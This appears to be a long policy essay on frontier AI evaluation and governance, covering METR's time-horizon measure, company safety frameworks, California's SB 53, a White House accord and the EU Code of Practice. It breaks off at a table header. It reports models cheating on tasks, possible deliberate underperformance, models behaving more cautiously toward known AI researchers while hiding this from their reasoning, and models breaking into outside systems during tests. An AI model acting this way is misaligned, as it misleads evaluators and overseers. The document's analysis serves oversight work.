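METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method used until the November revision. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. For the rest, METR relies on experts' estimates or on times from its quality checks.

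To test a model, METR's staff choose a harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. The model then gets six runs at each task in a separate, larger set. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

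where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on 15-minute tasks, 75% on one-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. A curve with k = 0.79 fits these results and crosses 50% at four hours, so the model's time horizon is four hours. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which on this curve is only 42 minutes.

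A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The horizon reflects a 50% success rate across tasks of that length, but a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

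METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so it can add harder tasks without starting a new scale. A 30-hour task fits on the same axis as a three-minute one. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, evaluators have to replace it, and 60% on the old test doesn't mean the same as 60% on the new one.

### Two new versions in twenty months

The time horizons below come from several versions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little. The figures for the two Claude Opus models are from a forecaster's essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

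| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model when METR introduced the measure | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable |
| November 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on new tasks | About a working week |

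METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to keep building longer ones. It had released a larger set in January. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how staff added tasks and rewrote or removed some that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. They also switched to Inspect, a widely used testing program from the UK AI Security Institute.

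To keep old and new results comparable, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, using the new tasks and software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. METR also kept both versions of the estimates on its website under separate labels.

The November revision added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The unit is still human working time, so in principle the 2026 horizon of a working week is comparable with the 2025 horizon of one hour. But Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the comparison depends on how accurate those estimates are. METR was already relying on estimates in January, when it had timed people on only five of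 its 31 long tasks.

Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow from one hour to 16 hours in a little over 14 months, which is how long the original measure and its January extension lasted before METR's warning. METR then took six months to release harder tasks, long enough for horizons to more than triple at the same rate. During those months, the measure was least reliable for the most capable models, the ones a regulator would worry about most.

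METR has released a new version of its task set about every ten months. The best models' time horizons grow about sevenfold in that time, so to last until the next version, each set needs tasks at least seven times longer than those models can manage at its release. If METR revised its tasks every three years, as Euro NCAP does with its crash tests, horizons would grow about a thousandfold between versions. METR has kept up, with one bad gap, because it is a single expert body that owns the test and can change it without anyone's consent.

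### How precise the figures are

When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them to find the 50% point. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them. With the slope from the earlier example, its horizon would be 46 hours. If it succeeded at 85% of them, its horizon would be 71 hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) confirms that choices in the analysis matter more as the tasks saturate. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Longer tasks help with this problem. With the January tasks, the upper end of the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, or from 22 hours to about 12 for an estimate of five hours.

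Those margins leave out some errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A model rated at ten hours might have a true horizon anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

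The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis, but the trend could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested. An error that affects all the human times equally also leaves models in the same order. The time horizon is therefore better suited to ranking models and tracking their progress than to deciding whether one has crossed a legal threshold. A factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress at the present rate. A forecaster can tolerate that difference, but a company whose launch depended on a ten-hour limit would contest it.

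The scale is also less even than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

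### What METR finds harder to measure

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. By comparison, GPQA, the science question set that includes GPQA Diamond, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. At the current pace, tasks would have to be about ten times longer a year later, and timing people on them would take 32,000 hours. The expense probably explains much of METR's shift towards estimated times.

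Money can't solve the problem of tasks that have no checkable answer. In November METR reported on a few such tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted in Faisal).

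Most real work is closer to these tasks than to METR's main set. METR has warned about this from the start, and it found that models did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate that models complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. These ratios are rough because companies' records of their staff's requests are a very different sample from METR's tasks. Still, the European fuel test also kept distinguishing between cars while its figures drifted away from results on the road, and a test's owner can miss such a drift if it only adds harder tasks of the same kind.

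### Access to models and evidence

METR can test a public model without the developer's permission, and its policy is to publish the result once it has an estimate it is confident in. A developer therefore can't withhold a bad score on a released model. But METR has limited staff and chooses which models to test. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Before a model's release, METR depends on the developer for information that ordinary customers don't get. For METR's assessment of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI provided access to the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions. METR had AI software review the reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The checklist answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report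 June-August 2025* (2025).

As tasks with checkable answers become less informative, METR needs more evidence from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and which findings relied on it.

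This is much better than silence because readers know that something is missing, but they still can't check the conclusions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, had told Krywko in September that an auditing scheme that begins by reserving a right to redact has already failed. Dario Amodei had promised that Anthropic would never redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for its reasons.

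### Models that recognise the person testing them

Even with full access, an evaluator may not see how a model treats other users. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, an independent nonprofit laboratory, reported in *User awareness in frontier models* that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. They gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that can include the user's email address in what the model reads. Seventy were well-known people in AI, 70 were invented people at the same organisations, 70 were celebrities from other fields, and 70 were invented members of the American public. The researchers asked the same questions under every identity.

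With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said. It rated its chances on very hard questions 1.5 points lower and marked other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented employees caused smaller shifts in the same direction. A few names had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

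The team then tried her name on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22, and by a statistically significant amount in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 30% of cases. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, so an evaluator who reads their reasoning will usually miss the effect.

A developer's staff and outside evaluators from well-known safety organisations may therefore see a more cautious model than the public gets. A fixed test with invented names and companies, by contrast, can miss how a model treats real and powerful people. A shared protocol could require evaluators to repeat each test under several randomly chosen identities, but that would reveal only differences between the identities they tried. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."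 Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's work when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that this is enough, since sampling can't reveal a problem before it happens.

So far the effects are small and mostly harmless. Zhong and colleagues measured what models reported and how they answered set questions. They found no change, on average, in outright refusals. In early trials, several tasks with clear right answers showed no effect, so METR's programming tasks are probably less susceptible than tests of a model's honesty or caution.

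### Fixing the method and leaving the tests open

METR's approach is costly because somebody has to keep making tasks. Government testers have instead tried to standardise the evaluation method and let evaluators choose the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, built on that draft in a best-practice document published in July 2026. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is meant for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks with automatic scoring.

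| Stage | What evaluators should do | What they should record or report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide why they are testing and define the ability concerned | The purpose of the test and what it leaves out |
| Choice of test | Check for saturation, leaked questions and unsuitable difficulty | What each benchmark measures and how that serves the purpose |
| Elicitation | Adjust prompts and settings on items kept apart from the final test | Each change, its reason and its effect, including settings they discarded |
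| Running | Start with small runs, then run each item several times | Full logs, the versions of model and code, and whether safeguards were on |
| Checking | Read transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model suspects a test | Margins of error, and any remarks by the model about being tested |

The network's most specific advice is on elicitation. It recommends that evaluators use two to five items to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80% to tune their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. This prevents them from tuning the model to the questions used for the final score, but it makes the score less precise. With 100 hacking tasks, perhaps 22 would be left for the final test. If a model solved half of those in one run each, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for all 100. The network treats these shares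 as a rule of thumb and recommends a smaller tuning share for very large tests.

The network based its advice on protocols on principles from NIST's draft. Evaluators should make results comparable, test under conditions close to real use and control costs. The network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find a model's limits. It refers evaluators to the draft for details on choosing objectives, matching types of test to tasks, elicitation and writing the code. The draft also covers testing models as agents, including the design of the harness and the isolated environment in which an agent works.

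The network's own document excludes agent tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task such as making a weapon. Most of the evidence about serious dangers comes from these kinds of tests. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step without saying which score would be alarming.

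Like a duty to report, a guide of this kind goes out of date slowly. If the evaluator publishes the records, the guide also makes it harder to present a lucky setting as a typical one. But, like trial registration, it can't make results comparable when evaluators pick different tests. METR's measure does give models a common scale, though it needs constant renewal.

### What changes without legal force

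A developer can refuse METR access before release, or ignore the network's advice in its own model reports, and neither group can compel it to do otherwise. No safeguard becomes compulsory when a model's time horizon passes a certain length. The time horizon and the network's guides improve testing at companies that cooperate, but they set no minimum standard for the others.

METR could easily revise its measure, partly because little depended on it. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for models with horizons above 10 hours, and METR had measured a model at 11 hours before the March correction. A 20% reduction would have put it at 8.8 hours. The developer would have had grounds to sue over the delay the safeguards caused, and METR would have had reason to fear publishing its mistake. A law that relied on such a measure would need to protect the body that corrects it and state in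 advance what happens to decisions based on the old figures.

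## Company safety frameworks and the rules built on them in the United States

METR and the government testers can offer developers a testing method, but each developer makes its promises about testing in its own safety framework, which it writes and can change. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives these promises some legal force. Whether this sets a minimum standard for testing depends on what the frameworks promise and how easily companies can promise less.

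### What the frameworks promised in 2025

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six others, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had made the promise but published nothing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made it. Because the system was voluntary, a company could publish no framework and face no penalty.

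The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

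The totals are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding benchmark, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also scored only what companies promise in the documents. A company may test more carefully than it promised, or fail to do much of what it promised. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The scores on evaluations are more informative than the totals. None of the twelve companies scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its test procedures, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Five gave no sign that their elicitation would match what a real attacker could do. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they would test.

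### Tracking changes between versions

A safety framework is a weak guarantee if the company can quietly rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firmly the company is bound, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

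Zhu then checked whether readers would learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and listed this in its changelog, so the change was announced. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and later removed the figure. It announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu counts the change as partially announced. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling external research and government access with a clause that leaves outside testing to its discretion. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog, so the change was silent.

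The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account of a revision doesn't identify. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts fully identified 140 of the changes, partly identified 134 and omitted 118. The silent revision rate is therefore 64% if partly identified changes count as silent (the strict version) and 30% if they don't (the lenient version).

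| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
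| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks were growing even as companies loosened existing ones. When the additions are counted, these changes make up just under half of all material changes.

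Weakenings were harder to detect than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Companies therefore mentioned the general subject of weakenings about as often as that of strengthenings, but were more likely to leave out the direction or substance of a weakening.

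Longer accounts of revisions didn't reliably help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but missed 27 of 86 material changes. A redline, which is a copy with every edit marked, works much better. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions. The one Zhu checked in full showed all five material changes, while the prose accounts released with it fully identified only three.

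### How reliable the counts are

One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 commitments, using Zhu's codebook as its instructions. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of them and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 found one error. Three fresh runs of the model then gave different codes for some commitments, and Zhu re-examined 249.

That re-examination and a final review cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Most corrections reclassified changes from silent to partially announced, a distinction that depends heavily on judgement. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was too low, by the usual standard, to support even tentative conclusions. No person other than Zhu coded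 the data, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. The strict rate falls to 49% if Zhu counts a whole section as announced when the changelog mentions one change in it. The direction of change is a more robust result, since the share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% whichever company one excludes, and is 70% without the changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment.

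### Corrections and retreats

Weakening a commitment can improve it. Companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone knew what form the dangers would take, and they should drop rules that prove unworkable. Meta's old rule required staff to withhold a high-risk model and reduce its risk to a moderate level. The new rule makes explicit that Meta may release such a model once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to that level.

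Anthropic made a similar defence of its largest revision, in February 2026. It had promised to pause the training of a sufficiently capable model until adequate security was in place. Version 3.0 promises such a delay mainly when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and that some risks need action by the whole industry. This defence is reasonable, but it also supports a common minimum standard, since the old promise was hard to keep mainly because rivals had not made it.

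Other changes look more like retreats. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Anthropic and Naver, which had the two highest scores for stating how often they would test, also replaced their testing schedules in 2026. Anthropic dropped its requirement to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for improved methods, and now publishes risk reports every three to six months. Naver replaced its goal of testing every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance, with assessments before and after launch. The new schedules may work as well as the old ones, but only Naver told readers that it had removed its old trigger.

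Some frameworks also tie a company's standards to its rivals' conduct. The second version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that already posed by competitors' models. Under such clauses, one developer's lack of care can lower the standards that other companies apply to themselves.

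Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat without a full list of changes and the reasons for them. The distinction matters less for whether a company has a real minimum standard, because a company that can lower its standard whenever it sees a good reason isn't really bound by it, even if most of its reasons are sound.

### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

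Developers can just as easily withdraw the voluntary access they give outside testers. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. People in Britain feared that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

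Anthropic may not have made this choice freely. Two weeks later, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the White House made a similar request for Mythos 5.1.

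Days after withholding the model, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, observes that both decisions could have been made in good faith, and that the public was relying on good faith in place of a regulator. Even the company with the highest-scoring framework could exclude one of its most capable outside testers without breaking any rule.

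### What California's law fixes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made some of these practices mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers of the most advanced models: publishing a framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents to the same office.

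| Part of the evaluation | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The dangers | Attention to catastrophic risks as the law defines them, including risks from models used only inside the company | Which other dangers to cover |
| The test | A description of how the company sets and assesses its danger thresholds | The tests, and the score that counts as alarming |
| The settings | No particular settings | The harness, tools, attempts and elicitation |
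| The reporting | The framework, a report with each new model, risk assessments and incident notices | Much of the detail |
| The tester | A description of the company's approach to outside evaluation | Whether to use outsiders, which ones, and on what terms |

The statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (Counsel Stack, 2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" a list of topics, which include thresholds, safeguards, governance and the security of unreleased models, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

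SB 53 requires a minimum level of disclosure but lets each company decide how demanding its own tests will be. Six of the companies that signed in Seoul could ignore their promise to publish a framework, but a large developer covered by SB 53 can't. The developer can still publish a poor framework, as long as the framework covers the listed topics and the developer follows it.

The law may favor companies that promise less. If one company commits to ten tests with outside review, another commits to testing "as appropriate", and both run nine tests without outside review, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but say it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, so the fine itself is a weak reason either to keep a promise or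 to avoid making one. Bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more.

There is little sign so far that the law has led companies to promise less. Zhu found that weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before the law took effect, and 72% afterwards. The strict silent rate was 60% in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones, but these are too few revisions to show whether the law raised or lowered it.

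In one small case, a legal minimum did lead a company to weaken its practice. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, giving the reason in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European code of practice both require a yearly review, but both allow more frequent ones.

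SB 53 requires developers to give a reason when they materially revise their safety frameworks, but a company can do so in general terms without saying which promises it weakened. Zhu would also require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A redline would largely meet this requirement, and companies could produce one easily because their staff already have both versions. Anthropic has gone somewhat beyond the law by promising a changelog for its separate compliance document. However, it has removed three earlier versions of that document from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

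### Trust but verify

Legislators left so much open because of an "evidence dilemma", described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. AI changes so fast that an early rule "risks entrenching ineffective policies", but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

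The fear that laws will entrench outdated tests is well founded, as the EU's old fuel test showed. Reporting duties go out of date slowly, and SB 53 sensibly concentrates on those. But if the purpose is to collect evidence, California also needs results it can compare. If ten companies each use their own private hacking test, state officials can't easily combine the risk assessments they receive. Researchers have the same problem when they pool results from registered clinical trials.

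Verification is the less developed half of the policy. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law gives officials no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so they have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough". The Carnegie report is more favourable and describes SB 53 as a first step, but it also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

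New York, with the RAISE Act, and Illinois, with S.B. 315, have since adopted similar frameworks, according to the same report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in these and other state bills on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. That consensus concerns documents, so a developer that satisfies several states may still run tests that no other developer uses.

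### The White House accord

The federal government took a lighter approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord followed disclosures by several of these companies that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

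*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

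The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI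 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they don't create a shared minimum, because the standards are internal and six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets. Companies must also hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so it's unclear what the auditors will measure them against. The auditors report to the board, and the four layers include no public report. The accord also doesn't prevent the "evaluator shopping" that worried Anthropic in June.

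The accord also covers only its six signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have safety frameworks, haven't signed it, and neither have the Chinese developers. If a minimum standard is needed because one company might be careless, an agreement that covers only companies willing to sign can't provide it.

### Regulatory capture

A rule is open to capture when the companies it covers can shape it to suit themselves. They can ask for requirements so expensive that only large companies can meet them, which keeps rivals out, or for requirements so weak that they already comply, which gives them official approval for doing nothing new.

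David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for federal testing "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the form such rules take. It already employs people to write long risk reports and has worked with outside evaluators for years, so a requirement to do both would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

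The US government hasn't published the rules for its own AI testing programme, which worries smaller developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies working with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit their models for review. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A test can therefore favour large companies if others can't take it, even if nobody designed it to.

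One reply is to exempt small companies, which protects start-ups from the cost of compliance. SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework and places fewer duties on the others. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would apply only above high thresholds for computation and for revenue or research spending. Such exemptions are less help to a large newcomer, or to a company that releases open models and can't recall them when a regulator objects.

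Supporters of codified evaluations can also reply that self-regulation gives companies more influence than a public rule does. A developer that chooses its own tests writes the standard, applies it and decides when to change it. Sacks welcomed the White House accord as proof that the six companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, yet the accord asks them to work out the standards among themselves. Anyone worried about companies writing a federal rule has at least as much reason to worry about that arrangement. When a legislature considers a bill in public, smaller rivals and critics can object before it becomes law.

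OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules and safeguards. But governments still depend on industry for knowledge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to build. Few people can build them, and many of them work for developers or may do so later. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report about California's law, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and a third contributor now works at the state office that receives the companies' risk assessments. Such moves spread expertise and don't show that anyone slanted their advice, but they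 make it harder to keep a standards body independent of the companies it tests.

Martino Lena suggests a way to limit the companies' influence without asking officials to design every test. Developers would still choose their own methods, but a regulator would publish a list of the points at which they have to make judgement calls, and each developer would have to state and explain its choice at each one. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model had the ability but declined to use it. That choice is cautious, and a rival that counted refusals as failures would make its model look safer. If both companies had to disclose the choice in the same place, readers could correct for it.

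## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Martino Lena addressed that proposal to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Act goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But the Act doesn't name any protocol, and the EU left the details to a Code of Practice.

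### How the Act and the Code fit together

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the AI Act. It appeared on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the work on dangerous abilities, set out the evaluation rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive evidence. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later.

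The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they said that the threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but warned that it might soon stop working as intended.

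Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers didn't sign either.

### What the Code fixes and what moves with practice

| Part of the evaluation | What the Code fixes | What changes as practice changes |
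|---|---|---|
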